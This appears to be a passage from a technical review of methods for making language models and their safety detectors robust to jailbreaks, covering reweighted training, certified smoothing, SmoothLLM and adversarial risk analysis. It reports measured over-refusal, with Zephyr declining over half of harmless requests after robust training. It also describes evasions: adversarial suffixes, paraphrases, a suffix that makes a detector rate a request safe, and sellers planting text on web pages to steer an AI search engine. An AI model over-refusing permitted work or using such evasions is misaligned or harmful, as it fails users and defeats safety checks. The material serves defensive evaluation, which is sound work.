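Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/λ). In the earlier example with 10% failures and a radius of 0.1, the best λ is 0.88, which makes each failure count 3.1 times as much as each success. WARDEN can learn λ gradually or solve for it at every training step. The rest of the training method is unchanged. The worst-case distribution contains only the perturbed prompts in the training data.

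Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to three training methods, including CAT and CAPO, and tested four models on 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They made the requests directly, with jailbreaks written by people, and with two automated attacks. For the version of WARDEN that solves for λ at every step, the table gives the average success rate over the four kinds of attack and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

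| Model and base method | Attack success, without → with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, without → with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% → 0.1% | 85% → 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% → 6.3% | 90% → 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
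| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

The result for Mistral with CAPO is impressive because attack success fell by more than half with little loss of usefulness. Zephyr showed a similar reduction but refused more than half of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that stronger robustness can lead to over-refusal, but their example is a version of Llama-3 that answered 65% of harmless requests, and they do not discuss the larger drop for Zephyr.

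The smaller differences may be noise, since one request out of 40 changes the success rate by 2.5 points for most attacks. Retraining a model with the same method can also change the success rate more than reweighting does. The publicly released CAT version of Llama-3 had an average attack success rate of 1.25%, while the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained had 6.25% without WARDEN and 4.5% with it. The released version answered only 85% of harmless requests. On Mistral with CAPO, keeping λ fixed at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than with no reweighting.

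### Choosing a prompt for the worst mix of tasks

An operator who cannot retrain the model can apply DRO to its instructions. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) extends a search method in which one language model writes candidate instructions, another carries them out, and a statistical model uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. It searches for the instruction with the best score under the worst weighting of the tasks, within a fixed radius of 0.1, instead of the best average score. Over 32 tasks, such as translation, sorting words and finding rhymes, mean accuracy rose from 0.719 to 0.756. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on 8 and fell on 6.

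These gains are in the average, which the method does not aim to improve. The lowest score on any task stayed at 0.15. Mean accuracy on the eight lowest-scoring tasks, which amounts to a CVaR over the worst quarter, fell from 0.34 to 0.33. Five of the six losses were on tasks where the original method scored about 50% or less.

The evidence for robustness to shift is also weak. The abstract reports that accuracy in rewriting informal text rose from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%, but the detailed results give 0.63 and 0.68. Most entries in the comparison of shifted and unshifted tests are blank. The paper also describes its ambiguity set as a KL ball in one place and a Wasserstein ball in another, so it is unclear which worst case the search optimised for.

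### How much a benchmark average depends on its mix

The same reasoning applies to a finished test. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly on one topic and 50% on another, and the first topic supplies 80% of the questions, the average is 86%. If each topic supplied half the questions, the average would be 72.5%. A total-variation radius of 0.1 allows the first topic's share to fall to 70%, which gives a worst-case average of 81.5%.

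Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY for this kind of dependence. They group a benchmark's questions by how similarly the model responds to them and compute the accuracy in each group. Each group's weight grows with its size and shrinks quickly as its accuracy departs from the average. HARMONY is the entropy of these weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and is highest when many groups of similar size have similar accuracy.

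They applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. To test whether it predicts fragile averages, they removed questions that closely resembled others, which made the mix more even. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high HARMONY, but it shifted considerably on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with low HARMONY, often by a statistically significant amount. A hospital that chose a model by its PubMedQA average could have chosen differently with a more balanced selection of the same questions.

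HARMONY is a less direct measure than the worst-case average, because it also falls when group sizes are unequal. In the two-topic example it is about 0.39. If the model were equally accurate on both topics, no change in the mix could affect its average, but HARMONY would still be 0.72 because of the 80 to 20 split. An evaluator who has the accuracy for each group can calculate the worst-case average in a line or two and say which shift it covers. Neither measure accounts for topics that the benchmark omits, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues state that HARMONY concerns the benchmark's internal mix, not external shift.

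### What the radius decides

The choice of radius often determines the decision. Suppose that one system prompt fails on 2% of billing questions and 20% of medication questions, while another fails on 5% and 8% respectively. If 90% of questions are about billing and the rest are about medication, the first prompt fails less often overall, at 3.8% against 5.3%. The second is better once medication questions exceed 20% of traffic, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.044. DRO therefore selects the second prompt for any radius above 0.044. At a radius of 0.1, for example, medication questions could reach 26% of traffic, and the worst-case failure rates are 6.6% for the first prompt and 5.8% for the second. Most operators would find it easier to judge whether medication questions might exceed 20% of traffic than to judge whether 0.044 is a reasonable radius.

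A KL radius of 0.1 excludes even some fairly ordinary changes. When flu rises from 10% to 30% of a hospital's notes, for example, the KL divergence is 0.15. A person who repeatedly sends just one of 1,000 test prompts produces a distribution with a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and someone who writes a prompt that is not in the test produces one with an infinite divergence. A small KL set therefore suits gradual changes in a large population of users much better than it suits an attacker.

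An evaluator could set the radius from sampling error alone. For 1,000 prompts, this gives a KL radius of about 0.002, which is far too small for most real shifts. She could also measure how much traffic has changed from month to month and allow for somewhat more, which assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. If she has unlabelled queries from the new population, she can reweight her calibration data towards that population instead of computing a worst case over many possible shifts.

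The experiments mostly treat the radius as a setting to tune. Zhang and colleagues chose the radius that best balanced robustness and usefulness on validation data, which for Mistral was a KL radius of about 0.1. Mandal and colleagues tried several and identified the best from the benchmark results they report. This is a reasonable way to train a better model, but the resulting radius is not an estimate of how far the deployment distribution will move.

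### The cost in average quality

On the training distribution, a robust choice can at best equal the choice that minimises average loss. In the example with two system prompts, the operator gives up 1.5 percentage points on today's traffic for protection against a change that may never come. Reward models trained by Mandal and colleagues lost 11 points on RewardBench when the radius rose to 0.4. Zephyr's refusals of harmless requests are the same kind of drawback.

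Several experiments instead found that robust training improved the average. In the DPO tests by Mandal and colleagues, accuracy on new examples from the training dataset rose steadily from 60.9% with ordinary training to 64.5% at a radius of 1. The theory concerns the loss that training minimises, whereas these tests measured accuracy on other examples, so the results do not contradict it. They do suggest that reweighting helps partly by focusing on hard examples or preventing overfitting. If so, better scores on a held-out dataset are weak evidence that the model can withstand the shifts in the ambiguity set.

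The held-out shifts are also ones the researchers could construct or download. Xu and colleagues moved preferences from fear towards anger by changing a single number. Kim and colleagues tested their method against mistaken labels by flipping labels at random, although real annotators often share the same mistakes. WARDEN's test was more demanding, because the CAT and CAPO versions were trained on perturbed embeddings and then tested on attacks written in words. But those attacks were already public, and Zhang and colleagues say that reweighting hard training examples does not guarantee robustness to very different new attacks.

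### A stated set or an unstated one

Defenders of DRO can reply that every alternative also assumes something about the future. Jian and Yang point out that ordinary DPO implicitly assumes that preferences in deployment match those in training, which is the same as choosing a radius of zero. Hardly anyone would defend that choice explicitly. Stating the set at least lets critics check the assumption. For example, a hospital told that the radius is 0.1 can work out that the set covers a rise in flu to 26% of its notes but not to 30%, and ask for a larger radius.

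The reply is convincing for evaluation, where the calculation takes seconds and the evaluator can report the worst case for several radii alongside the average. It is less convincing for training, because the algorithms approximate the worst case within small batches of examples and the proofs that they converge rely on simplified models. A developer who trains with a radius of 0.1 therefore has no guarantee that the finished network's risk stays below any particular level within that radius. She would have to test the finished model and recalculate the worst case. If she finds no failures, a KL set around the test results will again give a worst-case risk of zero, and she will need new prompts to learn more.

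## Certifying a safety detector against changed words

Reweighting the test prompts cannot account for an attacker who rewrites a prompt into text that is not among them. An evaluator can plan for some of these rewrites by replacing the set of distributions with a set of edited texts, such as every text that differs from one harmful request in at most two tokens. She then tries to prove that a safety detector, a guardrail that reads only the prompt, would catch them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a request of twelve tokens has about 165 billion such variants, too many to test one by one. Randomised smoothing, a technique best known from image recognition, makes a proof possible without testing every variant.

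### Averaging over random changes

The defender makes many copies of a prompt, changes some tokens in each copy at random, and runs the detector on every copy. The prompt's score is the share of copies that the detector flags:

g(x) = Σ p(z | x) f(z),

where p(z | x) is the probability that prompt x turns into copy z, and f(z) is 1 if the detector flags z and 0 otherwise. The system blocks the prompt if the score is at least a threshold τ.

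Changing one word can reverse the detector's verdict on a prompt, but it has less effect on the score because the random changes remove that word from many of the copies. This leads to a minimax problem in which the attacker picks the edit that gives the lowest score and the defender wants that score to be as high as possible. If the score is still at least τ for every edit of up to d tokens, no such edit gets past the system. The largest d for which this holds is the prompt's certified radius.

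### A knapsack of noisy copies

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the lowest score. Suppose each word in the request "kill someone with poison" is one token, and the noise blanks out each token with probability 0.5. This gives 16 equally probable copies. A detector that flags every copy in which "kill" or "poison" is still visible would flag 12 of them, so the score is 0.75.

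The attacker now replaces "poison" with another word. Eight of the original copies have the last word blanked out, and the edited prompt produces these with the same probability. The other eight show "poison", and the edited prompt cannot produce them.

The evaluator assumes nothing about the detector except its score of 0.75 on the original prompt, and asks which copies it would have to flag for the edited prompt to score as low as possible. This is a knapsack problem in which each copy's weight is its probability under the original prompt and its value is its probability under the edited one. The flagged copies must have a total weight of 0.75 and the lowest possible total value, so she starts with those that have the least value for their weight. The eight copies that show "poison" have a total probability of 0.5 under the original prompt and zero under the edited one. The remaining 0.25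 has to come from copies with the last word blanked out, which are equally likely under both prompts. The edited prompt therefore scores at least 0.25.

In general, if the noise blanks out each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens,

lowest score ≥ original score − (1 − β^d).

With two changed words, the bound in the example is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the certified radius is 1 for any threshold up to 0.25. The bound can be lower than the edited prompt's actual score. If the attacker changes only "poison", the detector in the example still flags every copy that shows "kill", so the edited prompt scores 0.5, while the bound for one changed word is 0.25. But Chen and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more from the original score alone, because for some detector with that original score, the edited prompt's score would fall to the bound.

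They also analyse noise that replaces tokens with random other tokens instead of blanks. For the same original score, this noise gives a radius at least as large as blanking does, but the two radii are nearly identical with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

### Two tokens, or six near the end

Chen and colleagues certified detectors on 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Each detector was a language model instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The noise changed 10% of tokens, and they used a second model to try to restore the text before passing it to the detector. They ran a million copies of each request and used a 99% lower confidence bound on the score. The table gives the average certified radius in tokens.

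| Detector | Blanked tokens | Randomly replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These numbers are small because the formula requires a high original score. With β = 0.1, the score must exceed 90% to certify one changed token, 99% for two and 99.9% for three. Even a detector that flags every copy has a guaranteed score of only 1% after two blanked-out tokens change. A rule that blocks a prompt when most copies look harmful therefore could not certify any changed tokens.

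Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 4.6 in 100,000, so the system blocks a prompt if about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. They chose this threshold by running the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of harmless prompts. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, 4.6 in 100,000 is the 99% upper bound on the prompt's score. They caution that this does not establish the false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 noisy copies of an ordinary question, the system would block that question. Raising the threshold to 1 in 100 cut the average radius over six configurations with blanked or replaced tokens from about 1.6 to between 0.8 and 0.9, and raising it to 1 in 10 cut it to zero.

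The low threshold also requires a lot of computation. For a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold, the operator needs about 100,000 detector runs to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag. Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end processors.

The radius is larger when the attacker can change only the end of the prompt. The first ten tokens stay fixed, the system appends padding, and the noise changes 25% of the tokens after the tenth. The Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with blanks. Both figures count substitutions within the padded region, so they do not show that the detector is safe against any six appended tokens. AdvBench requests are short, so the ten fixed tokens often contain much of the harmful content. Blanking out everything after them would make the radius infinite, but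 the detector would then ignore whatever the user wrote there.

### Why the certificate stops at the detector

In principle the same calculation covers a model's answers. The evaluator sets f(z) to 1 if the model's answer to copy z is safe, and the score becomes the probability of a safe answer. But if the noise blanks out a quarter of the tokens and the attacker changes two, the guaranteed probability is at most 0.25², or about 6%, even for a model that answers every noisy copy safely. A guarantee that at least 6% of answers will be safe is of no use, though a detector can still be useful with a guarantee that low, because the system can block a prompt even if very few of its noisy copies are flagged.

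A certificate for the detector does not cover what the model writes when a prompt gets through. It applies only to requests within two or three tokens of a harmful request already on the evaluator's list.

### Failing to find an attack and proving that none exists

Attacks give an upper bound on a defence's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a defence faces 100 harmful requests, and a determined attacker gets 20 of them past it. Its robustness is at most 80%, because a better attacker might succeed with more. If the evaluator can certify 30 of the others, its robustness is at least 30%. For the remaining 50, she knows only that nobody has found a working edit so far.

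Most deterministic defences that Chen and colleagues tested had nearly 0% robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of them. With defences that change the prompt at random, the models still refused between 62% and 88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues treat these higher figures with caution because randomness makes it hard for an attacker to tell whether a change has helped, so the search can stall even when working edits exist. The certificates cannot show how much of the measured robustness is real, because they cover far fewer than the 20 tokens the attacker could add and concern a detector's verdicts, not a model's refusals.

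### SmoothLLM's assumption about the attack

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of these randomised defences. It changes a fixed share of the characters in several copies of a prompt, has the model answer each copy, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked. Its original certificate covered the model's answers, but only by assuming that an adversarial suffix, a string the attacker appends to a harmful request, fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Under that assumption, the certificate only required calculating how often random changes would alter at least k characters of the suffix.

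Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success declined roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not drop to zero. Their certificate, published in November 2025, therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k or more changes. For one automated attack on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after k changes as

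0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which is below 5% from k = 6 onwards.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so a single copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or 93%. They recommend ten copies to reach a target of 95%. By their formula, a majority vote among ten would succeed more than 99.99% of the time, and three copies would be enough to reach the target.

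This improvement requires every copy to have the same independent chance of defeating the attack, but the 5% comes from a curve fitted to many attacks together. If one suffix in twenty survived almost any change and the others always failed, making more copies would not stop that one suffix. The certificate also does not cover attackers who adapt to the defence, and attacks in natural language need a larger k than automated strings. Chen and colleagues' certificate needs no such assumption about the attack, but it covers far fewer changes and applies only to the detector.

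### Insertions and deletions

If an attacker inserts one word at the start of a prompt, every later token moves by one place. A certificate that compares the original and altered prompts position by position then treats almost the whole prompt as changed. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, counts the insertion as a single change.

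*RS-Del* (2023) introduced certificates for edit distance that use random deletion as the noise, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied them to text classification. Deletion works because two texts that are a few edits apart can be reduced to the same text. Suppose the noise deletes each token with probability 0.9 and the original score is 0.95. If the attacker inserts three tokens, the noise removes all three with probability 0.9³, so the score is still at least 0.729 × 0.95, or about 0.69.

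In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of tokens from longer texts and again use a knapsack problem to find the worst case. They tested the method on Yelp reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens, each further edit multiplies the number of possible variants by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five more edits.

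A long review usually expresses its opinion in many places, so a classifier can often recognise that opinion even after many words are deleted. A harmful request may depend on only two or three words, in which case the same rate of deletion is much more damaging. Huang and colleagues did not test their certificates on jailbreaks.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) checks shortened versions of the prompt instead of averaging. To guard against suffixes, the system removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and blocks the prompt if the detector flags any shortened version. If the attacker has only appended text, and no more than the system removes, one of those versions is the original request, so the system catches the attack whenever the detector would have caught that request. This gives a much stronger guarantee against suffixes than smoothing does,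 but it can raise false alarms. For example, "Kill someone with kindness" becomes "kill someone" when the last two words are removed.

### Images alongside text

Smoothing works better on images, because an evaluator can add a little random noise to every pixel without hiding any part of the picture. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the same kind of answer with probability p > 0.5, no change to the image smaller than

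σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length over all pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the change spreads evenly over a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, this is about a third of one of the 256 usual brightness levels per value.

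Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, used randomized smoothing to certify free-text answers. They gave the model LLaVA 1.6 harmful requests together with an image, and a second language model classified the answers as harmful or harmless. Using 100 noisy images took 2.8 seconds on four processors and gave a certified radius about half as large as using 10,000. The certificate covers only changes to the image, so it does not protect against an attacker who also changes the text.

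Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid even if the judge's error rate is unknown, provided it is below 50%. The proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless answers. Suppose that 60% of answers are harmless, and the judge misses half of the harmful ones but makes no other mistakes. The judge would then rate 80% of answers as harmless, and the calculated radius would be 0.42 instead of the correct 0.13.

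An attacker may also change the text and the image together. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, consider posts whose picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together. Certifying a detector against changes to the text and changes to the image separately does not certify it against both at once. For example, if changing either the text or the image could lower a score from 0.9 to 0.6, each change alone would leave it above a threshold of 0.5, but both together might not. Delattre and colleagues calculate the worst case for both changes together, given the number of changed tokens and the amount of change to the image.

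### Edits that change the right verdict

The certificate for "kill someone with poison" covers every replacement for the last word, so at a threshold of 0.25 or less it guarantees that the system will also block the harmless phrase "kill someone with kindness". A larger radius is better only if the edited texts are still harmful.

Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens someone would have to change in each AdvBench request to remove its harmful meaning. The average was 3.12, so a detector that was always right could have an average radius of at most 2.12. GPT-4o's 2.02 is close to that limit. When GPT-4o restored the blanked-out text before a Llama-3-8B detector read it, the average radius rose to 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from its context even after the words that made it harmful have changed. The 2.76 may therefore partly reflect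 false alarms. The researchers did not have anyone else repeat their token estimates.

Suffixes raise the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that adding "do not answer this question" to a harmful request makes their detector rate it safe, and cite this as evidence that its true robustness is low. But elsewhere they accept that a reader could reasonably judge a request with such an ending harmless.

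Counting tokens also fails in the opposite direction, because an attacker can change every word and keep the meaning. Angell and colleagues tested paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original requests, but many were probably far outside a radius of two tokens. Chen and colleagues concede that their guarantees are less effective against long, natural-looking attacks. Under one such attack, Vicuna refused 66% of requests without a defence, but only 30% when the defence blanked out tokens and 16% when it replaced them. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

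Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to make the noise preserve the prompt's meaning by replacing words with synonyms and discarding copies whose meaning has changed too much. However, a language model first shortens the prompt to its most important words, and the certificate counts changes to this shortened version. An edit to the full prompt could change which words the model keeps, so the shortened version could contain more changes than the attacker made.

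### The case for a narrow guarantee

A certificate holds against every attacker who stays within its set of edits, even one who has read the proof and uses a method not yet invented. No amount of red-teaming can establish this. The certificate requires no assumption about which edits are likely. It needs only the detector's verdicts, so an evaluator can certify a detector without access to its internals. For a twelve-token request with a radius of two, a million detector runs cover all 165 billion variants.

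Certificates also help evaluators avoid reading too much into favourable test results. Without a lower bound, an evaluator might attribute 80% robustness under attack entirely to the defence, when it partly reflects the difficulty of finding successful attacks. Chen and colleagues recommend using certificates alongside red-teaming, monitoring and human oversight.

The bounds may also improve. The current worst case allows for any detector with the observed score, including implausible ones that flag a prompt but ignore a nearly identical one. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring scores on several related prompts, which would rule out many of these detectors, but they do not yet have an efficient way to solve the resulting problem.

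The case for these certificates is strongest where attackers can realistically make only small edits. Someone who disguises malware, for instance, has to keep the program working, and Huang and colleagues note that deletion-based smoothing has been effective in malware detection. A person asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions has no comparable constraint and can start again with a different sentence.

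## Predicting an attacker's choices with adversarial risk analysis

Whether someone tries again after a refusal depends on how much they want the answer and how much trouble another attempt would be. Certificates do not account for these factors. In adversarial risk analysis (ARA), the defender forecasts what the attacker will choose and plans against that forecast. Rios Insua and colleagues set out the approach in 2009, in response to problems in counterterrorism and corporate competition.

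### Solving the attacker's problem first

The defender begins with her own decision. For every defence d that she could adopt, she needs

expected loss of d = Σ π(a | d) × (expected loss from attack a against d),

where the sum runs over everything the attacker might do, including nothing, and π(a | d) is her probability that he chooses a when she has chosen d. Ordinary risk analysis supplies the losses. For a chatbot, a red team could estimate how often each kind of attack succeeds. Banks and colleagues consider π the hardest part to obtain.

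To estimate π(a | d), the probability that the attacker chooses attack a against defence d, the defender lists his options and assigns probability distributions to the chance of success he would expect from each and to what success would be worth to him. She assumes that he picks the option with the highest expected payoff. A computer draws one set of values from the distributions, finds the attacker's best option under those values, and repeats this thousands of times. Her estimate is the share of draws in which attack a is best. She does this for each defence, because a different defence can lead to a different attack, and adopts the defence with the lowest expected loss.

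Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty in this calculation. Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome, since the defender could not be sure whether an attack would succeed even if she knew which one was coming. Epistemic uncertainty is about the attacker's payoffs, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how he decides, since he may follow a habit or look for a game-theoretic equilibrium instead of maximising his payoff against a forecast. The defender can also assign a probability to each way of deciding.

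### A filter that deters some attackers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to put a filter in front of its chatbot. One potential attacker can make one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.2 without the filter and 0.05 with it. He values the time an attempt takes at 1 unit. The company thinks he could value a success at anything from 0 to 40 units, with all values equally likely. A success would cause the company a loss of 100.

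Without the filter, he attacks if 0.2 times his gain exceeds 1, that is, if his gain is above 5. The probability of that is 35/40, or 87.5%, so the expected harm is 0.875 × 0.2 × 100 = 17.5. With the filter, he attacks only if his gain is above 20. The probability of that is 50%, so the expected harm falls to 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5. The table compares this forecast with two simpler assumptions.

| Assumption | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Benefit of filter |
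|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker responds to the filter (ARA) | 17.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| The attack rate stays at 87.5% | 17.5 | 4.4 | 13.1 |
| The attacker always attacks | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The middle row treats an attack as a random event, like a fire. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, point out that a fire detector makes a fire less harmful but no less likely. A filter makes an attack less likely to succeed and also less worth attempting. A fixed attack rate accounts for only the first effect. Rios Insua and colleagues also found that few of the main methods of cybersecurity risk analysis explicitly consider attackers' intentions. Many of these methods also rate risks on a coarse grid of likelihood and severity, which can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

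If the filter cost 14, a company that assumed a fixed attack rate would wrongly reject it. A company that assumed constant attack would correctly accept it, because it would overstate the harm by 2.5 both with and without the filter and so estimate the reduction correctly. But it would wrongly accept a further measure that cost 3 and removed all the remaining harm, because it would estimate that harm at 5 when it is only 2.5.

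The forecast also depends on what the attacker believes. If he has not noticed the filter, he decides as if his chance of success were still 0.2, and the expected harm is 4.4, as in the middle row. If the company thinks his estimate could be anywhere between 0.025 and 0.1, it forecasts a 54% probability of attack and an expected harm of 2.7.

### What game theory would need to know

Game theory starts from similar options and payoffs but looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. When the attacker can see the defence before acting, the defender must know the attacker's payoffs and beliefs to find the equilibrium. With the filter in place, an attacker who would gain 19 from a success never attacks, while one who would gain 21 always does. The expected harm is therefore 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. No analyst could tell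 these two gains apart, so ARA averages over both.

When neither side can see the other's choice, each must also know the other's payoffs and know that the other knows them. This is the assumption of common knowledge. A refinement lets players keep some information private, but they must still agree, and know that they agree, on the probabilities of what that information might be. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) call both versions unrealistic in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. They also ask what a defender should do when a game has several equilibria, since she may prepare for one while her opponent plays another.

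Banks and colleagues concede that none of these objections is decisive, and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them. In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, an equilibrium strategy also limits the damage that any opponent can do, however he reasons. A defender who relies on a forecast lacks this protection, and can lose more if the attacker does something she thought unlikely.

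### What the attacker thinks the defender will do

If the company installs the filter but keeps it secret, the attacker has to guess whether it is there. A sensible guess depends on whether he thinks the company expects an attack, which depends on what he thinks the company believes about him, and so on without end.

Level-k thinking is one way to cut this short. A level-0 player acts without strategy, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 opponent. According to the studies that Banks and colleagues cite, people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Stopping early also reduces the number of judgments the defender has to make. For a level-1 analysis, she has to judge the attacker's payoffs, his beliefs about the outcomes, and his forecast of her choice. For a level-2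 analysis, she derives that forecast by judging what payoffs and beliefs about the outcomes he attributes to her, and what action he thinks she expects from him. She is unlikely to have much evidence for any of these additional judgments.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) recommends stopping at the level where the defender has no more information, and using a non-informative distribution there. In the filter example, she could treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for the attacker's probability that the filter is present. This gives a 77% probability that he attacks and an expected harm of 3.8 with the filter, compared with 2.5 if he knows about it. The company does better to announce the filter in this case, because a hidden filter deters fewer people. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an attacker who knows about the filter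 will study it and find a way round.

### Spam, malware and handwritten digits

The early experiments with ARA in machine learning used classifiers much simpler than a language model. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) built a spam filter and tested it on 4,601 emails. They recorded only which of 54 words each email contained. In the main experiment, a spammer could add one innocent-looking word to a message to get it past the filter.

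Suppose a message contains 20 of the 54 words. It may be unaltered, or a spammer may have added any one of the 20, so it has 21 possible originals. For each original, the method simulates spammers with different payoffs and beliefs to estimate how often one would have made that change. It then uses these estimates as weights to calculate the probability that the message is spam.

An ordinary naive Bayes filter classified 88.6% of messages correctly before the attack and 76.1% after it. The ARA filter classified 91.9% correctly under attack. The attacked ordinary filter let through 50% of the spam, while the ARA filter let through 18%. In further tests with up to two added words and two more email collections, a faster version of the ARA filter again did better than the ordinary filter, which missed all the spam in those two collections.

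Surprisingly, the ARA filter did better under attack than the ordinary filter did when there was no attack. Naveiro and colleagues attribute this mainly to fewer false alarms. The method's forecast was that spammers would almost always add a word, so the filter more readily let through legitimate messages that looked like unaltered spam. Unaltered spam could get through for the same reason, so this advantage depends on the forecast being accurate.

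The forecast was accurate in the main test because the simulated spammers' payoffs equalled the averages of the filter's distributions. Naveiro and colleagues then made the spammers' estimates of the chance of detection differ from those in the filter's model. Accuracy stayed above 87%, and the ARA filter performed better than a game-theoretic version that used one fixed estimate. The two performed about equally well when the spammers behaved as modelled. All the attacks in these tests were of kinds that the filter's model included.

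*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence that modelling the attacker's aims helps. The classifier sorted programs into harmless software and three kinds of malware, using 76 yes-or-no features. When an attacker could change one feature, accuracy fell from 68% to 52%. A defence that treated every possible original within one change of the observed program as equally likely also scored 52%. The ARA defence gave more weight to originals that an attacker would have had reason to change in that way, and scored 66%. As in the spam test, the defender's distributions were centred on the attacker's true values.

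An attack that slightly changed the pixels in images of handwritten digits cut a network's accuracy from 99% to 62%. Gallego and colleagues judged it infeasible to work back from an altered image to its possible originals, so they instead trained the network on simulated attacks, drawing the strength and length of each at random to reflect uncertainty about the attacker. They report that this made the network substantially more robust than ordinary adversarial training did. At one fairly low attack strength, however, the network scored about 93% with either kind of training and 87% with no defence.

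### From a classifier to a whole system

That comparison comes from *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024), which uses such test results as inputs to a larger model. The analyst divides a system into blocks, such as a car's cameras, location system and steering software. She estimates how likely an attack is to get into each block and to spread from one to the next, then simulates a year of attacks and adds up the losses. For targeted attacks, she uses ARA to forecast which system the attacker will choose and where he will try to get in.

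In the main example, a company rents out self-driving cars. A cyberterrorist group seeking notoriety and a criminal gang seeking money can each attack this company or one of two competitors. The company has 3,400 euros to spend on insurance and up to three defences. Of the 12 combinations that met the constraints, the best included the basic insurance, protection against inputs designed to fool the cars' AI, and software that manages updates and detects intruders. It cut the average loss in the worst 5% of simulated years (the CVaR) from 1.498 million euros to 72,756 euros. The case simplifies a real one, and the saving was calculated from the model's assumptions, not measured.

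In the model, an attack on a competitor causes the defender no loss, so part of the benefit of a defence can come from diverting attackers to competitors. This is reasonable for a car rental company but less reasonable for the safety of language models. If someone gives up on one company's chatbot and gets the same dangerous instructions from another's, the public is in no less danger, even though the first company's expected loss has fallen.

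### Sellers who manipulate an AI search engine

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) uses ordinary game theory to model two sellers competing for a search engine's recommendation. Either can add text to a web page that makes the language model favour its product. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If neither seller's attack succeeds, they share the market equally. If only one succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they again share the market equally, but it is worth only a fraction β of its former value because users trust the results less.

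The sellers compete in period after period, and once either has attacked, both attack for ever. Each therefore has to weigh a quick gain against a permanent loss. If a seller values a profit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same profit now, refraining from attacks is worthwhile when δ is at least

δ* = (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²).

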